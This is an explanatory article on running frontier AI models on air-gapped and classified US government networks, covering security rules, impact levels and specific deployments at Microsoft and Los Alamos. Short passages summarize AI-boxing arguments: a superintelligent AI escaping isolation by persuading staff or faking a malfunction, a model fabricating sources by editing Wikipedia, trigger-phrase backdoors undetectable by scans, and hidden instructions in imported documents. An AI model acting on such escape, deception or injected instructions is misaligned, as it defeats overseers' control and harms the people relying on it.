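# Frontier AI Models on Air-Gapped and Classified Government Networks

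## What network isolation is, and why it was once expected for advanced AI

Network isolation means running a computer system on a network with no connection to the internet or other outside networks. Governments have long kept secret files on such networks. Since 2024, several leading AI developers have also put their models on them, mainly for the US intelligence agencies and the US Department of Defense (the Pentagon, also called the Department of War since September 2025). Over the same period, those developers gave the public versions of their models web browsers, software tools and eventually control of users' computers. The same model can therefore run both on isolated networks and with web access, depending on the customer.

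### Weights, inference and air gaps

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models available at a given time. OpenAI's GPT-4, for example, was a frontier model in early 2024 but has long since stopped being one. Training produces a very large set of numbers, called weights, which make up the model and are saved as ordinary computer files. Anyone with a copy of the weights and suitable hardware can run the model.

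Running a trained model to produce answers is called inference. Software cuts the user's text into short pieces called tokens, and the model computes a probability for every token that might come next:

P(next token | text so far, weights)

The software picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation until the answer is complete. Each step uses the weights without changing them, and no step needs the internet. Most people reach a model over the internet only because the developer keeps the weights in its own data centres.

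Under the US government's official definition, two systems have an air gap between them if they have no physical connection and data passes from one to the other "only manually, under human control". CISA (2020), the government's cybersecurity agency, reprints this definition in a glossary. Someone therefore has to carry a model's weights onto an isolated network, and do the same for any newer model that replaces it.

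A classified network is a government network that officials have approved to hold information that is secret by law. They keep it separate from public networks. It is called classified because of the data it holds, whereas "air gap" describes how a network is wired. The two often go together, but a power station may air-gap a control system that holds no state secrets.

### One question on an isolated network

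Suppose an analyst at an intelligence agency wants to know which of several thousand secret reports on arms smuggling mention a certain port. Staff have already loaded a model's weights onto servers inside the network. Another program has split the reports into passages and turned each one into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for passages with similar meanings. A database on the same network stores the embeddings.

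The analyst types the question. A retrieval program turns it into an embedding too, finds the passages whose embeddings are closest to it, drops any the analyst isn't cleared to read, and adds the rest to the model's input along with the question. The model runs inference on this text and writes an answer that lists the reports it drew on. The answer travels over the internal network to the analyst's screen, and the record of the exchange goes onto a local disk. The question, the reports and the answer never leave the network, and the developer sees none of this unless it has its own cleared staff working inside.

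This arrangement is not unusual. In *ChatGPT plugins* (2023), OpenAI announced a retrieval program of the same general kind, which any organization could host itself. OpenAI noted that retrieval has no external effects and that the main risk is who has permission to see the data.

*Microsoft reveals AI that lives away from the internet for spies* (Manson, 2024) described an isolated GPT-4 that could read files but not learn from them, so an analyst's use left its weights unchanged. "You don't want it to learn on the questions that you're asking," William Chappell, a Microsoft technology chief, told Manson, in case the model later revealed what it had learned. This matters a good deal to an intelligence agency, because a model that learned from an analyst's questions might reveal them to a colleague with a lower clearance.

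An air-gapped model's knowledge goes out of date, because it has no information about events after its training except what staff bring in. The air gap also does not restrict what the model does inside the isolated network. If the agency lets the model run code, alter files or send commands to other machines, the lack of an internet connection will not prevent it from doing harm on that network.

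### The AI in a box

Philosophers and AI researchers were discussing isolation years before any government installed such a system, but because they worried that the AI itself might be dangerous. *Thinking inside the box* (Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2012) starts from the premise that human-level intelligence is probably not the upper limit for machines. A system far above human level would have great power to direct the future, and its goals might be flawed. The paper examines one partial remedy, an "Oracle AI" that does nothing except answer questions, and finds that even this design raises considerable problems of control.

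Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, returned to the idea in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). The philosopher John Danaher summarized the reasoning in a piece that the IEET, a technology-ethics institute, published in August 2014. The argument is that an AI is dangerous if it combines high intelligence, the right information and a wide array of actuators, meaning devices or channels through which it can act. Limiting the AI's information and actions may therefore limit the threat, without anyone having to determine what it wants. This approach is known as "boxing". In its simplest form, people put the AI in a physical container and let it act only through a few chosen channels.

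In a 2015 TED talk, *What happens when our computers get smarter than we are?*, Bostrom argued that a superintelligent system would eventually escape isolation, so it would have to share human values. Human hackers already cross air gaps by persuading employees to help them, he said, and a superintelligent system would presumably be better at it. It might also fake a malfunction so that its programmers would open it up and read whatever it wanted them to read. So the early writers recommended isolation as a precaution, but few of them considered it a solution.

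OpenAI also restricted a model's web access as a precaution. In *WebGPT*, Nakano, Hilton, Balaji and colleagues (2021) described a model that answered questions using a text-only browser. It could only send queries to the Bing search engine and follow existing links. They wrote that a model with access to web forms could edit Wikipedia to create a reliable-looking source for its own answer, and that training might reinforce this behaviour if the model stumbled on it. They judged the risk from their own model to be very low. For later models, they cited Bostrom and proposed that the burden of proof that web access is safe should rise with capabilities, "even at train time". They also suggested tripwire tests to catch exploitative behaviour early.

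The physicist Max Tegmark thought it had once been common wisdom to keep powerful AI isolated from the internet. In *The 'Don't Look Up' Thinking That Could Doom Us With AI*, Tegmark (2023) listed earlier warnings about what not to do with powerful AI, including "Don't connect it to the internet", and complained that the industry had ignored all of them. As an advocate's opinion piece, the article is good evidence of what people worried about AI safety had assumed, but rather weak evidence that any developer had ever promised to keep its models offline.

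### From reading web pages to operating computers, 2023 to 2026

Public products moved away from isolation. On 23 March 2023 OpenAI connected ChatGPT to a web browser, a program for running code, and outside services such as Expedia, Instacart and Slack. OpenAI restricted its own two tools. The browser could make only GET requests, which fetch pages, so it could not submit forms. The code ran behind a firewall with no internet access, to prevent unintended effects in the real world. Testers had found that plugins without safeguards could send fraudulent emails and get around safety restrictions. These limits applied the earlier idea of boxing to individual tools, while the model as a whole went online.

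In spring 2023, *AI Safety Newsletter #1*, from the US nonprofit Center for AI Safety, described keeping AI in a box as a prominent proposal for controlling advanced systems and said that plugins directly contradicted it. The newsletter also reported that, about a week after OpenAI's announcement, rival developer Anthropic gave its model access to Zapier, a service that let it act on more than 5,000 apps. It called competition a likely reason for Anthropic's move, but offered only the timing as evidence.

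The next large step was computer use, in which a model looks at images of a screen and issues mouse and keyboard commands. Anthropic's *Introducing computer use, a new Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and Claude 3.5 Haiku* (2024) announced a public beta on 22 October 2024. On 23 January 2025, OpenAI's *Introducing Operator* (2025) announced an agent (a system that carries out tasks over many steps) that could type, click and scroll in its own browser. Less than two years earlier, OpenAI had limited its browser to fetching pages. The company integrated Operator into ChatGPT in July 2025.

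In 2026 the models gained access to users' own machines. In January, Anthropic launched Claude Cowork, an agent that reads, changes and creates files on a user's computer (Nolan, *Anthropic launches Claude Cowork, a file-managing AI agent*, 2026). On 24 March, Anthropic also let Claude operate the desktop directly. According to The Decoder's *Claude Code and Cowork now let Anthropic's AI take control* (2026), Claude does this only when it finds no other way to reach a program, such as through a calendar or Slack connection.

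OpenAI released GPT-5.4 on 5 March, between those two launches. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-5.4, its most powerful model for enterprise work*, listed the ability to operate computers and software on its own among the model's main features. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.4* reported a success rate of 75.0% on OSWorld-Verified, which tests navigation of a desktop by screenshot, mouse and keyboard. Humans score 72.4% on the test, and the earlier GPT-5.2 scored 47.3%.

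OpenAI withdrew its own web browser, ChatGPT Atlas, after about ten months, as Hale (2026) reported in July in *OpenAI shuts down its Atlas browser after not even a year*. By October, however, ChatGPT's Work mode could fill in forms, send messages and download files in the tabs a user already had open in Google's Chrome, according to Rijo (2026) in *ChatGPT gains control of Chrome tabs to fill forms and send messages*. These include the operations that OpenAI had blocked in 2023. On 16 November, OpenAI's *More ways to move care forward with ChatGPT for Healthcare* introduced computer-use agents that work across healthcare software, a field with many private records but no state secrets.

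None of this quite refutes the rule in *WebGPT*. *WebGPT* asked for a heavier burden of proof, not a ban, and a developer could reply that it had met that burden. OpenAI placed GPT-5.4 in the "High" category for cyber capability under its safety framework, and responded with monitoring, access controls, and blocking of some higher-risk requests. It did not take the model off the internet. The stronger model got both more safeguards and more reach, which is hard to reconcile with the older expectation that isolation would tighten as models became more capable.

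### Two reasons for the same barrier

An air gap can serve secrecy or containment. For secrecy, it keeps classified information in and intruders out. Manson explained that spy agencies wanted a model cut off from the internet because data might leak or somebody might hack it, reasoning that would apply to any system holding classified data. Bostrom and *WebGPT* discuss containment, where the model itself is the source of danger and the air gap keeps it from sending messages, breaking into other systems or copying its weights elsewhere.

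Isolating a network to protect its data looks the same from outside as isolating it to contain a model, because both mean having no outside connection. The difference shows only when the data or the model changes.

| Situation | If secrecy is the reason | If containment is the reason |
|---|---|---|
| Weak model, secret files | Isolated | May be online |
| Highly capable model, public data | May be online | Isolated |
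| Highly capable model, secret files | Isolated | Isolated |
| A stronger model replaces a weaker one, same files | No change | Tighter isolation |

If the purpose of isolation is secrecy, it depends on the classification of the data and isn't needed where the data is unclassified. Even the newest model can then browse the web in one office and run behind an air gap in the next. Isolation meant to contain the model should instead tighten as models become more capable, even when they handle no sensitive data. It should also apply during training and testing, before any customer has the model. A frontier model on a classified network (the third row of the table) would be air-gapped for either reason, so its isolation alone is poor evidence that anyone feared the model.

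Real cases are less tidy than the table. The Pentagon assigns cloud systems impact levels based on how sensitive their data is, and some unclassified data is sensitive enough to need its own protection. The model's weights can also be the secret. A developer that fears theft will guard its best model most closely, which looks the same as containment from the outside, although the aim is to prevent theft. A customer may also ask for isolation because a procurement rule requires it or because they prefer it, without having any view on the model.

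Four questions help to tell these situations apart in any particular deployment:

1. Who required the isolation: a law or security rule, a purchasing office, the customer, or the developer?
2. What reason did they give?
3. Does the isolation follow the secrecy of the data or the capability of the model?
4. What may the model do inside?

The third question checks the answer to the second, because people do not always give their full reasons, and a supplier selling to an intelligence agency has a strong incentive to talk about security. If the developer also offers the same model to the public, fear of the model can hardly explain the air gap. The fourth question concerns a risk that remains whatever the answers to the other three. A model that only summarizes reports can mislead an analyst, but one with permission to change files or direct other machines can do damage within the network, and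 damage on a classified network may be unusually serious.

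## The rules that keep classified data on separate networks

US agencies that isolate an AI model on a classified network usually do so because security rules require it, and most of those rules are older than the model. A presidential order defines secret information and limits who may see it. Technical standards list the safeguards that government systems need, and an official then decides whether a particular system may run on a particular network. The Pentagon also has its own guide for cloud services, which contains the plainest requirement for isolation.

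### From the executive order to an official's decision

Executive Order 13526, issued by President Barack Obama on 29 December 2009, sets three levels of classification based on the harm that officials expect from unauthorized disclosure (Information Security Oversight Office, *Classified National Security Information*, 2009). Disclosing Confidential information could damage national security, disclosing Secret information could cause "serious damage", and disclosing Top Secret information could cause "exceptionally grave damage". A person may have access only if an agency has found them eligible, they have signed a nondisclosure agreement, and they need to know the information.

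The order's brief passage on computers requires agency heads, or the Director of National Intelligence for the intelligence agencies, to set procedures ensuring that networks holding classified information "prevent access by unauthorized persons" and preserve the information's integrity. The passage does not specify a method or mention the internet, so an agency might try to comply with passwords and encryption alone. More detailed, lower-level rules require a separate network.

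The order also requires people who summarize or extract classified information to carry its markings over to the new document. If a model summarizes ten Secret reports, the analyst who uses the summary has to treat it as Secret and can't paste it into an email on the unclassified network. The need-to-know condition applies inside the network as well, so a retrieval program has to filter reports for each analyst.

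The next layer is a set of standards for national security systems, which are government systems that handle classified information or serve certain military and intelligence purposes. An interagency committee sets these standards in CNSSI 1253. System owners rate each system, whether it holds a payroll database or a language model, for confidentiality, integrity and availability, based on how much harm would follow if outsiders read the data, if someone altered it, or if nobody could reach it. The rating determines which safeguards the system needs from a standard government catalogue, NIST SP 800-53. DISA's *Cloud Computing Mission Owner Security Requirements Guide* (2025), written by the agency that runs much of the Pentagon's network infrastructure, makes CNSSI 1253 the policy requirement "in all cases".

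Intelligence Community Directive 503 (ICD 503) governs how the intelligence agencies decide whether to let a system run. The current version, *Intelligence Community Information Environment Risk Management*, dates from 25 October 2024 and comes from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which coordinates the agencies. It defines an authorization as a management decision to "explicitly accept a defined level of risk" from operating a system at a particular security level in a specific environment. The authorizing official must be a government employee, so a supplier can't approve its own product. A separate security assessor examines the system first. The official then issues a written decision, with reasons, to allow the system, allow it under conditions, or refuse it.

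The official must approve each system separately on each "security fabric", such as Unclassified, Secret or Top Secret. An agency that already uses a chatbot on its unclassified network therefore needs another approval before it can use the same chatbot for Secret work.

ICD 503 does, however, require agencies to permit connections between authorized systems, including those of other agencies and foreign partners, if the connections meet common standards. According to the directive, a risk that one agency accepts in such an interconnected environment is effectively a risk for all of them. A model cut off from the internet can therefore still share a network with many people and machines.

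### Impact levels, and the trouble with "IL7"

DISA's *Cloud Service Provider (CSP) Security Requirements Guide (SRG)*, dated 30 January 2025, is the official source for the Pentagon's impact levels (IL). The scale originally had six levels. FedScoop's *DISA releases new cloud security requirement guide* explained that DISA folded levels 1 and 3 into levels 2 and 4 but kept the old numbers, leaving gaps in the scale.

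| Level | Data it covers | Network |
|---|---|---|
| IL2 | Unclassified information without special controls, such as public websites | Ordinary commercial cloud |
| IL4 | Controlled unclassified information: not secret, but subject to legal or policy limits on sharing | NIPRNet, the Pentagon's unclassified network |
| IL5 | Controlled unclassified information, and unclassified national security systems | NIPRNet |
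| IL6 | Classified information up to Secret | SIPRNet, the Pentagon's Secret network |
| "IL7" | No definition in the guide | No rule in the guide |

Isolation requirements become much stricter between IL5 and IL6. IL5 systems need strong protection, but they hold unclassified data, and the guide allows commercial data centres to serve them through controlled access points. According to Microsoft's *Department of Defense (DoD) Impact Level 6 (IL6)*, which summarizes the Pentagon's separation rules, an IL6 service must run on dedicated infrastructure in facilities approved for classified work. Its processing, storage and management systems must form a closed environment connected only to SIPRNet. Microsoft's page reference appears to come from an earlier edition of the guide, but the 2025 edition still has a section on separating the levels and a diagram of IL6 services attached to SIPRNet.

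Cloud companies normally run their data centres remotely, through management systems. If an engineer could restart an IL6 server from an ordinary office computer, an intruder on that computer might do the same. The rule blocks this route as well as the one customers use.

The meaning of "IL7" is less clear. In May 2026 a War Department press release announced that eight companies would deploy AI on "Impact Level 6 (IL6) and Impact Level 7 (IL7) network environments", but it did not explain IL7. Federal News Network's *DoD strikes deals with major tech firms to deploy AI* described IL7 as supporting "highly restricted data". "Highly restricted" is not a classification level either, since the executive order permits only its three terms unless a statute provides otherwise.

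DISA's guide has no IL7. It covers data up to Secret and leaves anything higher to other Pentagon policies. An earlier edition had a section called "Beyond Level 6", on cloud services for information above Secret, but *CC SRG v1r2 Revision History* records its removal "to alleviate confusion and any potential inaccuracy". Officials probably use IL7 as shorthand for networks above Secret. A claim of IL6 approval refers to a published standard, but the IL7 label alone doesn't establish which security rules a supplier has met.

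### Government clouds before and after the AI boom

AI developers could use isolated data centres that already existed. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, has Pentagon approval at IL2 for its ordinary US regions (groups of data centres), at IL4 and IL5 for its GovCloud region, and at IL6 for its Secret Region. AWS opened the Secret Region in 2017, five years before ChatGPT, so it did not design the region to contain a frontier model.

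Microsoft also runs Secret and Top Secret versions of its Azure cloud. In December 2022 the Pentagon awarded AWS, Microsoft, Google and Oracle places on the Joint Warfighting Cloud Capability, a shared contract for cloud services at every classification level. All four were among the eight companies in the May 2026 announcement.

DISA's *Cloud Computing Security Requirements Guide*, a set of slides on the scheme, stresses that the Pentagon grants provisional authorizations to cloud offerings, not to the companies that provide them. A provider with an approved storage service therefore can't simply add an AI service and call both approved. The government office using the service must choose the right impact level and have a written agreement with the provider that divides the security work between them.

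Mitchell (2026) reported in *AWS launches Secret-West cloud for defence contractors* that AWS had opened a new region for Secret work, where cleared defense contractors and some other organizations can build, test and run software. An AI supplier with the right clearances could test its product in a Secret environment and find faults before an agency installs it. AWS also offered US intelligence agencies up to $1 billion in cloud credits, according to Konkel (2026) in *AWS launches Secret Cloud for industry’s classified workloads*.

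On 30 June 2026, the NNSA, the agency responsible for US nuclear weapons, announced its own cloud with AWS for Secret and Restricted Data (NNSA, 2026). Restricted Data is nuclear weapons information that the Atomic Energy Act protects, so it is a statutory exception to the executive order's three terms. Here, too, the type of data determines which cloud an agency may use.

### How a new model version reaches a Secret network

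Suppose a developer publicly releases a new version of its model, and a Pentagon office wants to use it on a Secret network. The developer or a cloud company first packages the weights with the software that runs them. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, would fill about a terabyte.

Staff scan the files for malicious software, copy them to a disk and carry it across the gap. Some facilities use a one-way hardware link instead, which is convenient but doesn't meet the strict definition of an air gap. Staff then compare hashes computed on both sides to confirm that nothing changed in transit. A hash is a short code calculated from the entire file, and altering even one weight would almost certainly change it.

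Scanning reveals less about a model than about other software that goes through the same transfer. A virus scanner can find known malicious code in the inference software, or in weight files whose format can carry code, but it can't predict from the weights how the model will behave. If someone had trained the model to give bad answers whenever a certain phrase appeared, the scan would find nothing, and the hash would only confirm that the model had arrived unchanged.

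DISA's guide for mission owners, the government offices that use a cloud service, advises them to test security settings in a local environment that resembles the real one, because skipping this step may lead to a loss of required functions. Under ODNI's directive, an intelligence agency should normally accept another agency's security assessment without repeating it, but should still test any configuration differences in the new environment. Reusing an assessment can save a lot of time when a second agency adopts the same model.

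Such tests check that the system is secure and works, but they would not necessarily reveal that the new version makes more mistakes in summarizing intelligence reports or refuses questions that the old one answered. Language models often change in these ways between versions, while word processors rarely do. An agency that cares about these changes has to test the model's answers, perhaps on classified examples that the developer isn't allowed to see.

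The assessor then reports to the authorizing official, who accepts the risk, attaches conditions or rejects the system. An update probably has to repeat more of this process if it differs more from what the official approved. Replacing a model entirely, for example, is a bigger change than fixing a fault in the software around it. DISA's guide for cloud providers has a section on change control.

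People and hardware can delay the process even after approval. DISA sets minimum background investigations for a cloud provider's staff, and the executive order's conditions for access also apply to contractors. If the model fails on a Secret document, engineers without clearance can't see the document or the error log. A cleared colleague has to work on the problem inside the classified network or reproduce it with unclassified text.

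The network also has only the chips installed on it. A public cloud can shift a busy model onto spare machines elsewhere, but a Secret region can't use those machines, and a larger model may need new equipment. CoreWeave, which rents out computing power for AI, is selling to the classified market. *CoreWeave & Leidos are building a classified AI cloud for US spies* (Constantin, 2026) reported in July that the company would work with the defense contractor Leidos to run its AI cloud inside data centres accredited for highly sensitive intelligence.

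With this many steps, a Secret network can easily run an older model than the public does. The same steps would apply to an email program. ICD 503, which requires a system to be authorized on each network, does not mention AI and applies whether or not the system contains a model. The intelligence agencies have a separate directive on AI, ICD 505, which appears in ODNI's *Intelligence Community Directives*.

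Under ICD 503, the risk an official may accept also depends on how sensitive the information is. An official could treat a model's ability to write attack code as an additional risk and restrict what the model may do. But neither the directive nor the impact levels require stronger isolation for a more capable model, as a rule meant to contain models would.

### The breach of November 2026

A breach in late 2026 gives some idea of what separation achieves. Intruders got into a system that the CIA, ODNI and the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency used for open-source intelligence, the analysis of public and commercial material such as social media posts, satellite images and purchased data. *US spy agencies suffer breach of some unclassified information* (2026), a New York Times report republished by The Straits Times, cited officials and other people familiar with the matter who said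 the breach exposed unclassified information but did not put classified material at risk. Starks (2026), in *Unclassified intel system hit by hackers, affecting CIA, ODNI*, quoted a source who said the breach "did not involve our classified networks".

Some of those people believed the hackers had used Artex, an AI hacking tool released by a Chinese engineer. Investigators had not established who was responsible. Two people told the newspaper that early signs, including the use of Artex, pointed to China, but the use of Artex is weak evidence because the tool had been publicly available since July.

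Anonymous sources gave the reassurances about classified data, and neither report describes an attempt to reach a classified network. The case doesn't prove that separation stopped anyone, but it fits the purpose of the rules. An open-source system has to connect to the internet to work, so someone may eventually break into it. If it has no connection to the Secret network, the intruder has to find another way into that network.

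The breach may still have done harm. Ben Bernstein of the security company Huntress told Starks that an adversary could learn about US intelligence priorities and blind spots by watching what analysts search for. The executive order partly covers this problem by letting officials classify a collection of unclassified items if together they reveal something that the separate items do not, and that itself meets the standard for classification. Models are very good at connecting separate items, so an agency that uses one on only public data may still produce results that belong on a classified network.

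### What an air gap does not stop

An air gap gives little protection against people who already have access. In 2010 Chelsea Manning, a US Army intelligence analyst, copied hundreds of thousands of documents from classified networks and gave them to WikiLeaks. The following year the White House ordered reforms to the security of those networks in Executive Order 13587, which is listed on ISOO's *Classified National Security Information* page. ICD 503 now requires agencies to follow "zero trust" principles, under which systems must keep checking whether each user and machine should have access, rather than trusting them because they are inside the network. These checks matter more when a model can search a whole archive in seconds, because an insider who gets past them can find valuable files much faster.

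The transfers that keep an isolated network useful can also bring in an attack. In 2008, an infected flash drive in a US military laptop in the Middle East spread malicious code to both unclassified and classified systems, as William Lynn, then deputy defense secretary, disclosed two years later. Every model update carries the same risk, as does every batch of outside documents that staff import for the model to read. These documents may contain hidden instructions that the model follows as if they came from its user. The model couldn't send stolen files straight from an isolated network to the attacker, but it could still do damage inside the network.

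Separation does not keep a network running either. On 17 November 2026, a week before news of the breach, the National Security Agency's internal classified network was down after what the agency called "routine maintenance" (Tucker and Toropin, 2026, *Classified communications network at the National Security Agency goes down*). Officials ruled out a cyberattack, and *Classified NSA communications network down, people familiar say* (DiMolfetta, 2026) tentatively linked the outage to a series of software upgrades. The Straits Times reported that it lasted several days. US officials have said that AI is now uncovering software flaws that need quick repair. Isolated networks run much of the same software as other networks, so their staff also have more flaws to repair, and they have to bring each fix across the gap.

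## OpenAI models on isolated government computers, 2024 and 2025

OpenAI's models reached classified networks in two ways. In 2024 Microsoft, OpenAI's main investor and cloud provider, installed GPT-4 in a cloud it already ran for US intelligence agencies, which rent the service. In 2025 OpenAI delivered the weights of a newer model to Los Alamos National Laboratory, a government nuclear weapons laboratory in New Mexico, which runs them on its own supercomputer.

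### GPT-4 in Microsoft's Top Secret cloud

Microsoft already had an isolated network for GPT-4, its Azure Government Top Secret cloud, which opened to agencies in August 2021. Waters (2021) reported in *Top Secret Azure Cloud for Feds* that Microsoft's government clouds had their own data centres, their own staff of US citizens, and network fibre separate from the commercial cloud.

GPT-4 went live there on 2 May 2024. Microsoft announced it five days later at an AI conference in Washington, according to Gizmodo's *Microsoft Has a New Offline AI Service Designed for U.S. Spies* (2024). Manson reported that the project had taken 18 months, so it began around the time of ChatGPT's launch and before the public release of GPT-4. The work included overhauling an existing AI supercomputer in Iowa, though it is unclear whether that machine now runs the isolated model or only helped Microsoft prepare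 it. Microsoft's William Chappell called the work a passion project and said the team wasn't sure at first how to do it.

Microsoft described this as the first time a major language model had run fully separated from the internet. That is probably true only of models whose developers keep the weights private. Meta had released the weights of Llama 2 for download in July 2023, and anyone could run them on a computer with no internet connection. The novelty was running a model as strong as GPT-4 on a network for Top Secret data.

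Chappell said about 10,000 people could in theory use the service. It could read files, answer questions and write code. The service was "live" in that it worked, but the intelligence agencies still had to test and accredit it before analysts could rely on it for daily work. The CIA and ODNI did not respond to Manson's questions, so the public account of the launch comes almost entirely from Microsoft.

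The agencies had some reason to check Microsoft's work carefully. Gizmodo noted that a recent Department of Homeland Security review had blamed the company for exposing senior officials' emails and concluded that its security culture "requires an overhaul". An air gap blocks many remote attacks, but agencies using the Top Secret cloud still depend on Microsoft's software and staff.

### Leaks, haste and a British doubt

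Microsoft isolated GPT-4 mainly to keep secret data from leaking. Every question sent to an outside server would have moved classified text off the network. An air gap does not prevent leaks between users inside the network, so Microsoft also kept the model static, or "clean", as Chappell put it.

Inference does not change a model's weights, whether the model is public or isolated. Gizmodo was therefore mistaken when it contrasted the static model with most AI models, which it said learn from the files people upload. A public provider may, however, store conversations and use them to train a later model. In the Top Secret cloud, according to Microsoft's *Unlocking new possibilities* (2025), prompts and outputs stay inside the cloud's boundary, OpenAI has no access to them, and nobody uses them to train other models.

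Microsoft allows one exception, which is that a customer may fine-tune a model, or train it further on the customer's own examples. Fine-tuned models sometimes repeat pieces of those examples word for word, so an agency that fine-tuned a model on Top Secret reports would have to limit access to people cleared to read all of them, or accept that some users might see text they shouldn't.

Sheetal Patel, an assistant director of the CIA, gave competition as a reason for wanting the model. "There is a race to get generative AI onto intelligence data," she told a conference in April 2024, and said she wanted the United States to win it. In the remarks Manson quoted, Patel argued for speed and did not discuss isolation. The CIA had already launched a ChatGPT-like service for unclassified work in 2023, and its officials wanted something similar for more sensitive files.

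The chief data scientist at GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, was less keen. The Stack (2024) identified him only as "Adam C". In an article he co-wrote in September 2023, he accepted that language models could help with repetitive tasks, but argued that intelligence work also needs counterfactual reasoning, which means working out what would follow if some fact were different. He thought the models of the time were unlikely to manage it. In April 2024, according to a social media post by Shashank Joshi of The Economist, he told an audience at the Alan Turing Institute that apparent reasoning by language models always turned out to be memorization. He reportedly called them "a really sketchy technology" for analysts who have an obligation to be right, and wasn't sure people would still be discussing them in two to four years.

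The April remarks are second-hand, and the forecast was wrong. The claim about memorization is also hard to defend for the reasoning models that agencies have adopted since. His worry about accuracy has held up better. An air gap doesn't make a model's answers more reliable, and may make them slightly less so, because an isolated model can't check facts against recent public sources.

### Authorization and newer models

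On 16 January 2025, eight and a half months after the launch, Microsoft announced that Azure OpenAI Service, through which Azure customers use OpenAI's models, had authorization for Top Secret work under ICD 503. DISA approved the service for Secret data at IL6 in early February, according to *Azure OpenAI Service now authorized for all U.S. Government data classification levels* (Phillips, 2025). The Top Secret approval could come before the Secret one because the intelligence agencies and DISA each authorize systems for their own networks.

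By January 2025 the Top Secret cloud offered GPT-4o, which works with images as well as text. Microsoft also obtained authorization for Azure Machine Learning, a set of tools agencies can use to run openly available models or build their own. Phillips named Palantir, which sells data-analysis software to governments, as an early user of OpenAI's models in both the Secret and Top Secret clouds. Some analysts may therefore use the models through Palantir's software rather than a Microsoft chat window.

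Newer models needed newer hardware, so Microsoft added NVIDIA's H200 chips to both classified clouds. It announced the addition in *Unlocking New Possibilities*, a separate post with nearly the same title as the January one.

On 15 January 2026, a year after the Top Secret authorization, Microsoft's *Announcing GPT-5.2 Availability* (2026) introduced what was then OpenAI's newest reasoning model. GPT-5.2 reached the Top Secret cloud about five weeks after its public release, compared with nearly 14 months for GPT-4, which was released in March 2023. Microsoft attributed the faster schedule to government customers' requests for quicker access and said it was working on better support for agents.

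The classified clouds may have fallen behind the unclassified one again later in the year. A product guide updated in August 2026 (Sanfilippo, 2024, *Azure Government*) listed GPT-5.2 in the Secret and Top Secret clouds among recent improvements. On 9 September, Microsoft announced on its *Azure Government* blog three GPT-5.6 models and a service for running agents in Azure Government, which handles unclassified work.

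### OpenAI's weights at Los Alamos

On 30 January 2025, OpenAI's *Strengthening America's AI leadership with the U.S. National Laboratories* (2025) announced an agreement to put o1 "or another o-series model" on Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos. The o-series are reasoning models, which OpenAI trained to work through many intermediate steps before answering. The same day, Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) announced that Venado would move to a classified network, where researchers from Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia would share it. These three laboratories design and maintain US nuclear weapons. OpenAI said it would work with Microsoft on the deployment but did not explain Microsoft's role.

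The only detailed account of the transfer is Joshua Keating's April 2026 Vox article, *What happened when they installed ChatGPT on a nuclear supercomputer*, written after he visited the laboratory. Keating reported that an OpenAI representative arrived in May 2025 with armed security, carrying the weights of the o3 model in locked metal briefcases. OpenAI has not published o3's size, but a portable drive can hold several terabytes, so the briefcases were probably for security rather than space.

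In their announcements, OpenAI and the laboratory did not say how the files were moved or whether anyone had encrypted them. On 28 August 2025, Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) confirmed that Venado was running o3. NNSA (2025), the nuclear weapons agency that oversees the laboratory, issued almost the same text but referred only to "o-series" models.

It is less certain when Venado joined the classified network. According to Vox, researchers first used o3 for a wide range of science, and the machine moved to the secure network in August. The laboratory's announcement of 28 August dated the move to "earlier this year", a slightly odd way to describe something that had happened that month, and its wording suggests that o3 came after the move. Los Alamos National Laboratory's *The knowledge issue* (2026), the spring 2026 issue of the laboratory's magazine, supports Vox on when the model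 arrived, dating the start of OpenAI models on Venado to "about a year ago". The move must have happened between the January and August announcements, and only Vox gives a month.

If Vox has the order of events right, o3 was on Venado for about three months before the machine held nuclear secrets. Vox described the laboratory's computers as a closed system with no connection to the wider internet, but it is unclear whether Venado was already isolated in May.

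### What the laboratories do with Venado

Venado dates from 2024 and has 2,560 NVIDIA Grace Hopper superchips, each combining an ordinary processor with an AI chip. In August 2025 it was the 19th-fastest supercomputer in the world. The laboratory said its national security research on the machine would include studying how plutonium ages and ensuring "effective guardrails against biological threats".

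Much of this work is simulation. The United States last conducted a nuclear explosive test in 1992, so the laboratories use calculations and the records of more than 1,000 earlier tests to judge whether ageing weapons still work. Gary Grider, who directs high-performance computing at Los Alamos, told Vox that staff can give a simulated weapon a defect and "blow it up 1000 different ways". These simulations don't need a language model. Researchers use o3 separately, typing questions at their desktop computers much as the public uses ChatGPT.

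Grider was surprised by "how fast people became dependent on it". Mike Lang, who directs Los Alamos National Laboratory's National Security AI Office, suggested that AI could help find explosives that are safer to handle or weapon parts that are cheaper to make. Outsiders can't check how much o3 has contributed to classified work. In a later notice marking a year of partnership with OpenAI, Los Alamos reported that the laboratories had increased their use of the models on Venado.

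Vox also called the old test records "training data" for artificial intelligence. This is weak evidence that anyone has retrained o3 on nuclear secrets. The laboratory could instead train its own smaller models on the records, or let o3 read the relevant passages without changing its weights.

Los Alamos already does something similar with Terrier, a chatbot on its classified network that searches more than two million weapons documents and answers with results from them. The team behind it calculated that one person would need about 2,000 years to catalogue the laboratory's eight decades of records by hand. One of the team's harder problems was ensuring users had both the clearance and the need to know for each file. The laboratory's magazine did not name Terrier's language models, so Terrier shows what a model can do on that network but not what o3 does there.

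Moving Venado cut off scientific projects that were using the machine. Vox gave this as a big reason for two new supercomputers, Mission and Vision, one for weapons research and the other for less classified science. In July 2026, NNSA (2026) said Hewlett Packard Enterprise would build both with NVIDIA's Vera Rubin chips.

### Who controls the hardware and the weights

| | OpenAI models in Azure Top Secret | o3 on Venado |
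|---|---|---|
| Hardware | Microsoft's isolated data centres | A government supercomputer, which the contractor Triad National Security runs for NNSA |
| Where the weights are | On Microsoft's servers | On the laboratory's machine |
| Who can install a new model | Microsoft, subject to government authorization | Probably OpenAI and the laboratory together, through another delivery |
| Users | Authorized agencies and their partners | Researchers at three laboratories |
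| What OpenAI can see | No prompts or outputs, according to Microsoft | Not public, though OpenAI planned for cleared staff to advise |

An agency in the Top Secret cloud sends text to a service and receives an answer, so it doesn't need the weight files. Microsoft could in principle withdraw a model by having its cleared staff remove it. But an agency that runs an openly available model through Azure Machine Learning can keep its own copy of the weights and reinstall them elsewhere.

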